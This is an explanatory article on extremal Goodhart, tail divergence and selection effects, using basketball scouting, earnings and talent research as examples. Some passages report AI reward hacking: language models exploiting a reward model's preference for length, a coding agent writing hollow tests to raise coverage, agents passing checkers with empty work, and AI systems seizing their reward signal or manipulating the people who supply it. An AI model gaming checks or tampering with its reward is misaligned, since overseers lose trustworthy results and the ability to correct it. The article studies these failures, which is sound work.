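# Extremal Goodhart: why proxies fail outside the range where they were observed

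## What it means for a proxy to fail at its extremes

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is impossible or impractical to measure directly. Schools use exam marks in place of learning, and doctors use cholesterol levels in place of the heart attacks they hope to prevent. Extremal Goodhart is one way a proxy can fail. Someone pushes the proxy to values, or into situations, unlike those in which people saw it track the goal, and it stops tracking the goal.

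Extremal Goodhart is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Most people know a later, catchier version of the remark, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That version explains little, because quite different mechanisms can make it true, and they call for different remedies.

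A basketball scout wants men who will play well, so ability is the *goal*, written G. Ability takes months to judge, so the scout goes by height, which takes seconds to measure. Height is the *proxy*, written M. The scout has watched a few thousand men play, nearly all of them between 1.70 and 2.10 metres tall, and on average the taller ones played better. Those men make up the *observed range*, the cases in which the scout saw how proxy and goal go together. The *reference distribution* is the probability distribution of cases before anyone optimizes the proxy. Here it is the mix of heights and abilities the scout would find by stopping men at random in the street.

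Selection is a simple form of optimization. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models it as picking a threshold c and admitting only the cases with M ≥ c. Raising c means optimizing harder. Another way to optimize harder is to take the tallest of n men and increase n. Suppose men's heights follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. The tallest of ten men will then be about 186 cm on average, the tallest of a thousand about 198 cm, and the tallest of a million about 209 cm. The men in the gym have a different distribution of heights from men in general because the scout selected them for height. This is an example of *distribution shift*, in which someone applies a rule to cases that follow a different distribution from the cases used to learn it.

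Scouts are right to look at tall people, but their evidence for height is a correlation, which is an average over a reference distribution in which most men are of ordinary height. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal in a reference distribution does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected goal. The same work notes that this does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that optimizing harder always makes things worse.

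### Robert Wadlow and the taste for sugar

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced the term "extremal Goodhart" in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. By his definition, a world with an extreme proxy value may have little in common with the "ordinary worlds" where people saw the proxy and the goal go together. A "world" here is any case under consideration, such as a man, a diet or a plan.

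His main example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. Wadlow's height was caused by a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball. A scout who chose players by height alone would still pick him over everyone else on record.

On the bell curve from the gym, Wadlow stood almost 14 standard deviations above the assumed mean. A normal distribution puts the chance of a man being at least that tall below one in 10^40. The ordinary variation that makes one man 180 cm and another 190 does not produce such a height. Some other process has to, and in Wadlow's case it was a pituitary disorder, which also took away the ability. The scout's experience was sound within its range, but it included no men with this disorder.

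Gathering more data of the usual kind would not have helped much either. Garrabrant points out that very high proxy values may be so rare in nature that they can occur with low values of the goal without removing the overall correlation. Adding one man like Wadlow to a survey of a million men would barely change the correlation between height and ability. The scout could report that correlation precisely and still be wrong about the man the rule ranks first.

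Garrabrant's other example is the human taste for sugar. Humans evolved to like sugars because sugars were correlated with nutrition and survival in the ancestral environment, where sugar was scarce. People then optimized for sugar, ate far too much of it, and became less healthy. The goal is health, the proxy is sweetness, and the observed range is the food our ancestors could find.

A reader objected in the comments that sweetness had tracked calories and a hungry ancestor would have benefited from a modern snack cake, so nobody had gamed the proxy. The reader argued that evolution had left people with an unlimited liking for something that eventually does more harm than good. Garrabrant replied that this was what he meant. He also conceded that a mismatch between old data and new circumstances is not always Goodhart's law. He counts it as Goodhart's law when the circumstances differ because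 the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone is optimizing it. A basketball scout's rule of choosing tall men is therefore a case of extremal Goodhart if it fails because the scout kept insisting on taller men, but not if it fails because the league moved the hoop.

Garrabrant set the extremal kind beside three others:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, anyone who selects for the proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal, so the tallest man available is probably not the best player available.
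- In *causal* Goodhart, proxy and goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy directly, say by putting the players in high heels, does nothing for the goal.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people learn which proxy is in use and bend it to their own ends, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant kept the four kinds of Goodhart failure but split the extremal kind into cases where people learned too simple a relation between the proxy and the goal and cases where that relation changes past some point.

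Abram Demski and Garrabrant returned to the scheme in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. They compare regressional failure to interpolation, or estimating between known points, and extremal failure to extrapolation, or estimating beyond them. They say the four kinds appear at roughly successive levels of optimization power, with regressional failure first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They find the extremal kind "especially scary" because it may come with little or no warning. An observer may see no sign of it under weak optimization. A scout who has only chosen among men under two metres could have an excellent record but no information about what happens at 2.72 metres. This is a reason to test a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends, though such a test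 can be expensive or dangerous when the pressure is high.

### Tail divergence is a different failure

People often confuse extremal Goodhart with *tail divergence*, a milder effect better known by the phrase "the tails come apart". When two variables are imperfectly correlated, the cases that are highest on one are usually not the highest on the other. In Garrabrant's basketball example, the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 metres) tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

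This can happen without any change in the relation between height and ability. Height helps, but so do other traits, and the tallest man is unlikely to have the most of all of them. A scout who expects the tallest recruit to be the best in the country will be disappointed. Still, in the ordinary case a seven-footer is a better bet than a man of average height, and a scout who knows only heights should keep picking the tallest. Selecting more strongly for height still raises ability on average, but by less than a naive reading of the proxy would suggest.

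In Wadlow's case, the scout does worse by selecting harder for height. Ability rises with height through the range the scout knows, but somewhere beyond that range, even taller men are tall for a different reason and play worse. Garrabrant therefore advises choosing the option with the largest proxy value only when regressional failure is the sole concern. For extremal failure, he advises choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads into a domain drastically different from the one where the proxy was learned.

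Garrabrant classifies tail divergence as regressional Goodhart, along with regression to the mean and the winner's curse (the tendency of a winning bid to be an overestimate). Manheim and Garrabrant give "Tails come apart" as another name for regressional Goodhart. One reader commented on the 2017 post that tail divergence seemed to belong with extremal Goodhart, because the usual scatter plot of it was almost exactly what Garrabrant's abstract example had brought to mind. The reader also wondered whether extremal Goodhart was only a special case of regressional Goodhart. This reading is easy to fall into because both failures appear at the far end of the plot and both involve a top scorer who disappoints the scout.

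Garrabrant's post contains a test that settles, at least for clean cases, whether tail divergence is regressional or extremal. The test assumes that proxy and goal follow a correlated normal distribution, with nothing cut off or added. The expected goal then rises in a straight line with the proxy, even at extreme values, so extremal failure disappears, though it can return once something limits which combinations of proxy and goal are possible. Regressional failure remains, and so does tail divergence, since the tallest man in such a population is still probably not the best player. Tail divergence is therefore regressional by this test, and Garrabrant's classification looks right.

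*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a later post on the same forum, takes a third position, that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law at all. If seven-footers are on average better than men of 6 feet 3, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure at the top, so no regularity has collapsed. On this view, it is obvious that we cannot perfectly optimize what we cannot perfectly measure, but the post allows that tail divergence surprises people and that the category might be worth keeping for that reason. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already drawn the connection to tail divergence more clearly. The two sides disagree mostly about what the word "Goodhart" should cover, and neither claims that tail divergence by itself makes further selection harmful.

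Whether more selection still helps depends on what kind of error separates the proxy from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very basic model, M = G + ξ, in which the proxy M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. When ξ follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law appears. When ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are less rare than enormous successes, the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top values of M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates the result as two regimes. In the weak regime, further optimization becomes useless, while in the strong regime, the expected goal falls as optimization continues. Hard selection can still lower the goal in this model even though the same formula holds for every case, including the extremes. A goal that falls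 while the proxy rises is therefore good evidence of something beyond mild, well-behaved noise, but it does not show that the cause is extremal.

This inference arises in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They optimized language models against a reward model, which is a learned proxy that scores a system's outputs, and tracked a second, "gold" score that stood in for the goal. They showed that if the gold score were normally distributed, and the noise were independent and either normal or confined to a narrow band, the gold score would have to rise whenever the proxy did. In their experiments it did not always rise. They concluded that either the noise broke those assumptions or some other kind of Goodhart was present, and they expected the extremal kind to be mainly responsible. Their illustration resembles the scout's tape measure. If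 longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, even at lengths where longer is no longer better. They offered the extremal explanation as an interpretation of the curves and did not test it separately.

### Looser uses of the word

Much of the later writing on AI describes Garrabrant's idea of extremal Goodhart in different terms. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, uses the language of distribution shift. In its account, strong optimization pushes a model's outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data covered only thinly, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

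Other papers use the term more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) defines extremal Goodhart as the case in which, past some threshold, further optimization of the proxy makes the true objective worse. Its example is an AI coding agent told to maximize test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. The agent writes tests that pass trivially and check none of the logic. By the same reasoning, the paper labels as extremal a whole category of 2,243 recorded agent runs in which the agent satisfied an automatic checker with hollow work.

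That definition classifies a failure by its result, whereas Garrabrant's classifies it by its mechanism, so a case can fit one without fitting the other. An agent that writes empty tests raises the coverage figure without improving the code. In Garrabrant's scheme this looks at least as much like the causal kind as the extremal kind, and an agent could do it on an ordinary program whose coverage is not extreme. The thick-tailed errors of the M = G + ξ model would also count as extremal under the looser definition, although the relation between M and G never changes in that model.

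The boundaries between Garrabrant's own categories are also unclear. *Embedded Agency* discusses AI systems that seize control of their reward signal or manipulate the people who supply it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this might be extremal Goodhart, since typical actions involve no such tampering but the highest-scoring ones tend to. They add that it might equally be causal Goodhart or a fifth kind, and they don't settle the question.

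## Why correlated variables diverge at their extremes

Gregory Lewis gave the best-known explanation of tail divergence in a 2014 essay aimed partly at effective altruists, who look for the charities and careers that do the most good. He had noticed that the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players, and that the richest people are clever but not the cleverest. Trade-offs may explain some cases. Very tall basketball players might lose agility, and a tennis player who practises only the serve might neglect the rest of the game. Lewis guessed that such hidden trade-offs were common, but he looked for an explanation that does not depend on them, because tail divergence occurs almost everywhere and it would be odd if every pair of variables had its own trade-off.

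### The ellipse and the head count

Lewis began with a scatter plot of two correlated variables, X and Y, such as a proxy and a goal. The points on such a plot usually form a tilted ellipse. The *correlation* r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (negative values mean that Y falls as X rises). The ellipse is narrower when r is higher, but its ends are rounded for any r below 1. The point with the highest X, at the far right, is therefore different from the point with the highest Y, at the top.

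Suppose we measure both variables in standard deviations from their means, r is 0.8, and the ellipse extends to 3 in each direction. Its rightmost point has X = 3 and Y = 2.4, and its topmost point has X = 2.4 and Y = 3. The ellipse is a contour line of the distribution, so some cases fall outside it. In a small sample with a high correlation, the rounded parts of the ellipse may contain no cases, and one case can easily come first on both variables.

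Lewis explains the pattern in the picture with a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits are independent, normally distributed and equally important, and more of either always makes a person richer. Someone 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence has a huge advantage, but is probably about average in conscientiousness. Very few people are that intelligent, so probably none of them is also extraordinarily conscientious.

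Lewis put ten people at +4 standard deviations in intelligence and around 500 at +3. (A normal distribution gives nearer 430, which makes little difference.) The most conscientious of the ten will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, so their two scores add up to 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above the mean, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore usually comes from the +3 group, even though the average person at +4 is richer.

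Lewis added a geometric version, which contains an error. It subtracts the mean from each variable and treats the resulting values as the coordinates of an arrow, with one dimension for every case. Lewis wrote that the cosine of the angle between the two arrows equals R-squared, the share of the variance in one variable that the other accounts for. The cosine actually equals r, the square root of R-squared here. He concluded that with an R-squared of 0.5, someone at +4 on the predictor should be at only +2 on the outcome. The right figure is about +2.8, because r is then about 0.71. One person in 44 reaches +2, but only about one in 430 reaches +2.8, so the error considerably exaggerates the divergence.

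### What to expect from the top scorer

The normal distribution allows us to put numbers on the argument. Let X and Y be *standard* normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that are jointly normal with correlation r. Then Y behaves like

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. Z stands for everything else that affects Y, which for the scout means agility, stamina, coaching and luck. Since Z averages zero whatever X is, the expected value of Y for a case with X = x is

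E[Y | X = x] = rx.

The highest of 1,000 scores on X (the 198 cm man in the height example) averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.8, this top scorer averages 0.8 × 3.24 ≈ 2.6 on Y. The highest of the 1,000 scores on Y also averages 3.24, so the top scorer on X falls short of the top performer on Y by about 0.65 standard deviations on average. A Y score of 2.6 is still high, since only about five people in a thousand exceed it.

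With a million people, the top scorer on X averages 4.86 on X and about 3.9 on Y. Around 50 people in a million exceed that Y score. The top scorer on X therefore ranks further from first place on Y than in the smaller population, but has a higher Y score and percentile. Both results follow from the same linear relationship between X and expected Y.

### The chance that one case tops both lists

It is a stricter question how often the same case comes first on both X and Y. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, ask it about the weather: did two stations have their heaviest rain on the same day? For a sample of n cases, they give the exact chance as

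p_n = n E[F(X, Y)^(n−1)],

where F(x, y) is the probability that a random case falls below x on one variable and below y on the other. One case tops both lists if the other n − 1 all fall below it on both, and any of the n cases could be the one that does so. Only the rankings matter, so it makes no difference whether the scout measures height in centimetres or on some other scale that keeps the men in the same order.

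With two cases, the same one comes first on both lists if the difference in X and the difference in Y have the same sign. For normal variables, the chance of this is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is two in three for r = 0.5 and about 80% for r = 0.8. Larger samples have no such simple formula, so the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, used simulations to find the correlation needed for even odds that the same case comes first on both lists. It was about 0.78 with 10 cases, 0.91 with 100 and 0.92 with 193. In psychology or medicine, these would be very high correlations between a predictor and an outcome.

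Gwern's simulations suggest that the benefit of a correlation between X and Y, relative to luck, grows with n, although he writes that it fades out and that the chance of the same case being highest on both approaches 1/n, as if they were unrelated. In a run with a correlation of about 0.25, that chance was 0.179 with 10 cases and 0.111 with 20, which is 1.8 and 2.2 times what it would be for unrelated variables.

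The mistake is easy to make. Statisticians have known since 1960 that the largest X and the largest Y in a normal sample become independent as n grows, for any r below 1. This implies that the chance of a double maximum goes to zero, but it doesn't give the rate. Gwern also relied on an exact formula for a different joint distribution, the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula (a *copula* describes how the rankings of two variables are related, regardless of their units). In that distribution, the chance does fall like 1/n. It matches the normal case when n is 2, but when n is 20 it is 0.077, compared with 0.111 for the normal distribution.

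To get the rate for the normal case, we can use a coefficient that Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, introduced for variables that are nearly independent at their extremes. Call it η. The probability that a case is in the top 1/n on both variables falls roughly as n^(−1/η). For independent variables η is 1/2, which gives 1/n², as it should. For the normal distribution η is (1 + r)/2, as *Modeling asymptotically independent spatial extremes based on Laplace random fields* (2015) notes. Multiply by n, because there are n cases, and the expected number in the top 1/n on both lists is roughly

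n × n^(−2/(1+r)) = n^(−(1−r)/(1+r)).

A case that tops both lists will normally come from this small corner, so the chance of a double maximum falls at the same rate. The exponent is −1 when r = 0, but −1/3 when r = 0.5 and only −1/9 when r = 0.8. A logarithmic factor makes the fall somewhat steeper. *Asymptotic tail dependence of the normal copula* (Kondo, Saito and Taniguchi, 2012) derives this factor as (log n)^(−r/(1+r)). With r = 0.25, the two factors together predict that going from 10 cases to 20 will multiply the chance by 0.63, compared with 0.62 in Gwern's simulations.

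Two other lines of work agree with this rate. Gnedin (1998), in *Records from a multivariate normal sample*, studied the chance that the newest case beats all earlier ones on every variable at once. A double maximum is n times as likely, because any of the n cases can be the one that achieves it. Van der Hofstad and Honnappa (2019), in *Large Deviations of Bivariate Gaussian Extrema*, studied samples whose largest X and largest Y are both higher than usual for the sample size. At the lower edge of the range their result covers, the exponent for a single case supplying both maxima is again −(1−r)/(1+r).

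They also found that when both maxima are high enough, they are more likely to come from one exceptional case than from two separate ones. For r = 0.8, their formula puts the switch at maxima only about 6% above the usual level in very large samples. A scout who hears that this year's tallest man and best player both broke all records has some reason to suspect they are the same man.

The extremes of two variables diverge more slowly than the phrase "the tails come apart" suggests, at least when the correlation is strong. Under a normal distribution with r = 0.95, the chance that the same case out of a million ranks highest on both variables is roughly one in three, though Gwern describes this as nearly impossible even at that correlation.

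### Tail dependence

Some share of the cases in the top 1% on X are also in the top 1% on Y. As the cutoff for both narrows to the top 0.1%, the top 0.01%, and so on, this share approaches a value called the *tail dependence* of X and Y. For a joint normal distribution, the tail dependence is zero for any correlation r below 1.

People often take this to mean that normal variables have nothing to do with each other in the tails. Kondo and his co-authors dispute that, using figures for r = 0.5:

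| Top share on X | Share also at the top on Y, if unrelated | Share also at the top on Y, normal with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 12.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% |

The last column goes to zero, but much more slowly than the column for unrelated variables. Someone in the top 0.1% on X is 54 times as likely as a random person to be in the top 0.1% on Y. In practice, we never reach the limit. *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* (2013) warns of the opposite error, which is to assume that tail dependence is permanent. Variables can be clearly dependent at every observable level and still be independent in the limit, so a model that makes this assumption will extrapolate badly from them.

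Some pairs of variables do have permanent tail dependence. One example is Student's *t* distribution, which *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) considers alongside the normal. Its scatter plot also has elliptical contours, but its tails are thicker. We can build a *t*-distributed pair by dividing two correlated normal variables by the same random quantity. Occasionally this quantity is tiny, and then both variables tend to be very large together. This happens more often, and the tails are thicker, when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower. With four degrees of freedom and r = 0.5, the share in the last column of the table would level off at about 25% instead of going to zero.

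In ordinary times, stock market sectors rise and fall largely for sector-specific reasons, but in a crash they fall together. A normal distribution fitted to ordinary days therefore greatly underestimates how often different sectors have bad days together.

The difference also matters for double maxima. Dombry and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the chance that one case has both the largest X and the largest Y goes to zero as the sample grows only if the two maxima become independent in the limit. With tail dependence, the chance approaches a positive value. Lewis's ellipse therefore can't fully explain the divergence, since the *t* distribution has the same ellipses but also has tail dependence. Divergence at the extremes depends on whether the things that produce an extreme X also tend to produce an extreme Y. In the toy model of wealth they don't, because extreme intelligence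 doesn't change conscientiousness.

### Narrow slices and selected samples

It's tempting to say that the correlation between X and Y gets weaker in the tail. It does, but it also gets weaker in any other narrow slice of the data. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. A slice cuts down the variation in X and leaves all the variation due to other causes, so these other causes account for more of the differences that remain. If the variance of X inside the slice is v, the correlation there is

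r√v / √(r²v + 1 − r²).

With r = 0.8 in the whole population, the correlation among the top 10% on X is about 0.48. In the middle 10%, from the 45th to the 55th percentile, it is only about 0.10. The correlation is higher in the top slice because its X values are more spread out. The top slice includes everyone at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, whereas everyone in the middle slice is within about an eighth of a standard deviation of it. In both slices, expected Y rises by 0.8 units for every extra unit of X, so the weak correlation in the middle doesn't mean that X stops mattering for average people.

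Studying only tall players weakens the correlation between height and ability, but if the relationship is linear, it doesn't change the slope, which is how much ability increases on average with each extra centimetre. A scout who studied only players above two metres might therefore find a weak correlation and decide that height no longer helped, so the slope is a better check.

Selecting on a combination of X and Y can make them negatively correlated among the selected cases, even if they are unrelated in the full population. This is called *Berkson's paradox*. Suppose a college admits students on the sum of their mathematics and verbal scores, which are uncorrelated among applicants. Applicants who are weak in one subject need a strong score in the other to get in, so the two scores are negatively correlated among admitted students, although neither ability harms the other. If the scores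 follow normal distributions and the college takes the top 10% on the sum, a correlation of zero among applicants becomes about −0.7 among students. Even a correlation of +0.5 becomes about −0.3.

Selection effects can easily be mistaken for an extremal failure. Suppose professional teams pick players on height and skill together. An analyst who looks only at professionals may well find that the taller ones are less skilled, and may report that height is harmful beyond some point. But among all the men the teams chose from, the taller ones could be as skilled as the rest, or more so. A relation that really does reverse at high values would look much the same in this sample, so the analyst also needs to look at the men who were turned down.

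A predictor can still work even when its top scorer is not the top performer. If the scout measures a thousand men, and height and ability have a correlation of 0.8 (far higher than anyone would expect in reality), the tallest man will not be the best in about three samples out of four. A higher correlation makes this mismatch less likely at a given sample size, but as Gwern points out in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, even a correlation of 0.9999 will produce it if the sample is large enough. He adds that a selection procedure that requires candidates to be the best at everything will rarely pick the best candidate overall.

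Lewis advises donors to be less confident in their choice, and perhaps to spread their money sooner, because the charity that looks best is probably not the best one. But donors don't know which of the others is better, so the charity with the highest estimate is still the best single bet, as the tallest man is for the scout. To show that taller men stop being better bets above some height, the scout would have to find that men above that height play worse on average than men slightly below it, in a sample not already selected for ability.

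## Whether top scorers on a predictor are also top performers

Three things could explain why the person who scores highest on a predictor is not the best performer. Under plain tail divergence, average performance rises with the predictor across its whole range, and the top scorer is outperformed only because other factors also affect performance. The relation might instead level off, so that higher scores no longer bring better performance. Or it might reverse, so that people at the very top do worse on average than people slightly below them. Researchers have reported evidence for all three in people.

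### Sweden's highest earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their cognitive ability scores from a compulsory military conscription test. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability stopped rising, at a modest 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off at high occupational prestige, though less clearly. Linköping University (2023) reported that differences in prestige between doctors, judges and accountants, for example, did not follow differences in cognitive ability.

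Tail divergence under a normal distribution does not explain the flat top of the Swedish curve. If earnings rank is converted to a normal score and is jointly normal with ability, average ability rises in proportion to that score. The 90th percentile of earners is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% average 2.67. The top 1% should therefore be about twice as far above average in ability as men at the 90th percentile, whatever the correlation. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) describes the curve as essentially flat over that range. Chance is not a good explanation for the flatness either, since the average of 590 men (1% of the sample) has a standard error of only about 0.04 standard deviations. The slight dip at the very top is less certain, because two groups of that size could easily differ by 0.1 standard deviations by chance.

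A plateau could still arise either because ability stops raising wages beyond some level or because luck has a thick tail, as the error does in the M = G + ξ model. If most very high incomes come from extreme luck, the average ability of the highest-earning men can level off even if an extra point of ability is worth the same to everyone. Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau for a related reason, expecting social background and cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success, to matter more than ability at the top.

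Their study can't distinguish between these two explanations because it measures how able high earners are. An employer who hires on test scores needs to know how well high scorers will perform, and performance can keep rising with test scores even when ability stays flat among the highest earners.

Terviö examined both questions using the military test scores of 476,000 Finnish men and, in his main analysis, their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish curve closely resembled the Swedish one. Within the top tenth, average ability rose faster with each percentile. In the top 1% of earners, 29% of the men had the highest of the nine test grades, whereas in Sweden the share with that grade fell steeply above the 97th percentile. His data recorded the highest wages as a single value, but this would tend to flatten the top of the curve, so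 it can't explain the steepness. His note is a first draft marked "very preliminary".

Terviö later published a fuller study, with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, of over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. According to its abstract, which the economist Tyler Cowen quotes in his blog post *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored about 1 standard deviation higher than median earners. The lowest scores were almost absent among the top earners, and the patterns were very similar in the two countries.

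The title of Cowen's post makes a stronger claim than these figures support. If ability and earnings are jointly normal, a plot of average ability against earnings percentile also gets steeper near the top, because the top percentiles are further apart in standard deviations than the middle ones. In Terviö's Finnish data, men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile on the test, men at the 90th averaged the 68th, and men in the top 1% averaged the 80th. A joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.43 gives 60, 66 and 80. The upper part of the Finnish curve is therefore about what we would expect if ability mattered equally at every level of earnings.

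The Finnish and Norwegian results rule out a plateau or reversal in those countries, at least down to single percentiles of earnings. They fit plain tail divergence well. Terviö wrote in his draft that the reason Sweden differs "remains a mystery". The Swedish plateau may be real, but it is weak evidence for a general rule because two neighbouring countries with much larger samples don't show it. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the Swedish study covered only men and only cognitive skills.

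### Prodigies and champions

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. They concluded that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people, and that among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had performed worse when young than the others.

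In sport, 82% of international-level juniors never reached that level as seniors, and 72% of international-level seniors had not reached it as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combined these figures by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. The result was about 13%, so they describe the two groups as nearly 90% different people. They got similar figures when they compared the world's top ten chess players under 14 with the adult top ten.

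Even a strong predictor would give much the same result. Suppose junior and senior performance follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65, which is high for talent selection. About 87% of the top 1% of seniors would still not have been in the top 1% as juniors, yet a top junior's odds of becoming a top senior would be about 37 times those of other juniors. Güllich and colleagues estimated the corresponding odds ratio at 49 in seven real samples totaling 1.8 million athletes. They say the two findings don't conflict, because more than 99% of young athletes never reach international junior championships, and even a tiny success rate among so many produces most of the champions.

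The same measure is even less informative when the two lists have different lengths. Using data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running study of gifted children, and a second dataset, Güllich and colleagues found that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for salary were 99% different people. Because the second list is five times as long, the figure would have been 80% even if every one of those children had become a top earner. It would have been about 99% if ability and salary were unrelated. The reported figure is close to that value, but a correlation of 0.43, as in the Finnish example, would give 95%. The difference between 95% and 99% is a narrow basis for any conclusion about exceptional ability, especially when the two halves of the calculation come from different datasets.

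The best adult performers reportedly did worse early on than those just below them, which tail divergence alone doesn't predict. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three as adults had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower. World-class athletes had progressed more slowly as juniors than national-class athletes, and had practised more in other sports. Early in their careers, Nobel laureates' work was cited less than that of nominees who never won. The differences in early progress were moderate, between 0.41 and 0.56 standard deviations.

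Güllich and colleagues considered range restriction and regression to the mean as explanations, and answered that neither would turn a positive relation negative. This is correct, but it leaves out Berkson's paradox. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias* (2025), objected that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection".

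Whether he is right depends on how people got into each sample. If junior and adult performance follow a joint normal distribution and a researcher selects the best adults purely on adult performance, the better adults should still have been slightly better as juniors, so the relation does not reverse. Selection reverses it when early success also helps people get into the sample. For example, a former junior star who becomes a mediocre adult may keep a place on a national squad, while an equally mediocre adult without that past has already quit, so the national-class group contains too many early stars. Similarly, brilliant early work could earn a scientist a Nobel nomination even if the later work was less impressive.

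The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this concern with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's relationship with performance among elite adults, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines "elite". Selection can also create trade-offs between causes of success. Among champions, early success will tend to be negatively related to other advantages, as mathematics and verbal scores are among the college's students, and practice in other sports could look important for this reason.

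Selection isn't needed to explain the chess result. It compares 15 players with 9 others, all extremely good, so any true difference in their early ratings would probably be small and could easily go either way. The largest of the effects on early progress, 0.56, comes from these 24 players and has a standard error of roughly 0.4. The athletics results are harder to dismiss because they cover thousands of people, and there are plausible reasons for a real reversal in sport. Teenagers who reach puberty early, are among the oldest in their age group or have specialised early tend to do well as juniors, but *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36% in Olympic Talent Promotion Programs* notes that these advantages shrink or even reverse by adulthood. Like Robert Wadlow, though to a lesser degree, a boy who wins at 14 because he has already finished growing has an extreme score for a reason that won't help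 him later.

The review shows that most champions were not prodigies, but tail divergence could still be the reason, and the review doesn't establish a reversal. Its advice that early top performance is "not a sensible selection criterion" goes too far. A coach choosing among juniors needs to know how the very best 14-year-olds turn out compared with those just below them, including the ones who quit. The odds ratio of 49 doesn't make that comparison, because it compares international juniors with everyone else, including hobbyists, but it is a good reason not to ignore early results.

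### Can there be too much talent?

Claims that too much of a good trait hurts often depend on a curve fitted to data with very few extreme cases. In *Never Too Much*, Gula and colleagues (2021) re-examined the claim that American professional basketball teams with too many top players win fewer games. They followed the original procedure and fitted a parabola relating a team's share of top players to its share of games won. The parabola's downward bend was statistically significant (p = 0.014). It peaked when 52% of the players were top players, and the most talented team had 64%. But only 27 data points, or 9% of the total, lay beyond the peak.

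A parabola that bends downwards must eventually fall, so one fitted to the data may show a peak and a decline even if winning merely levels off as talent increases. A significant bend therefore doesn't distinguish a plateau from a reversal. Showing a reversal requires estimating the slope separately among the most talented teams, and 27 data points give only a rough estimate. Even a convincing decline would concern the mix of players in a team and would not mean that any player was too good.

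The Finnish data offer a better test for individuals, because Terviö also sorted men by test score and looked at their later earnings. Average earnings rank rose almost linearly from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster above that, for both the cognitive test and a personality test of traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. He also cites research by Aghion and colleagues that linked Finnish test scores to patents. About 7% of men with the highest visuospatial score were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median, and the share rose all the way up the cognitive scale.

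These results are evidence against both a plateau and a reversal in the usual range of ability, including its top percentile. They can't rule out harm to something other than earnings and patents, or a decline among the top one in ten thousand, which an average over the top percentile would hide. But they give employers no reason to stop preferring higher scorers.

### Happiness in Finland and Costa Rica

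In 2018, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extended tail divergence from people to concepts. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotions, and African countries when surveys ask how meaningful people find their lives. In ordinary cases these measures agree. A rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain on any of them, so a child who learns the word "happy" from such cases cannot tell which measure the word refers to. Two people could therefore agree on almost every question about happiness while meaning slightly different things by it, and discover the difference only when asked whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

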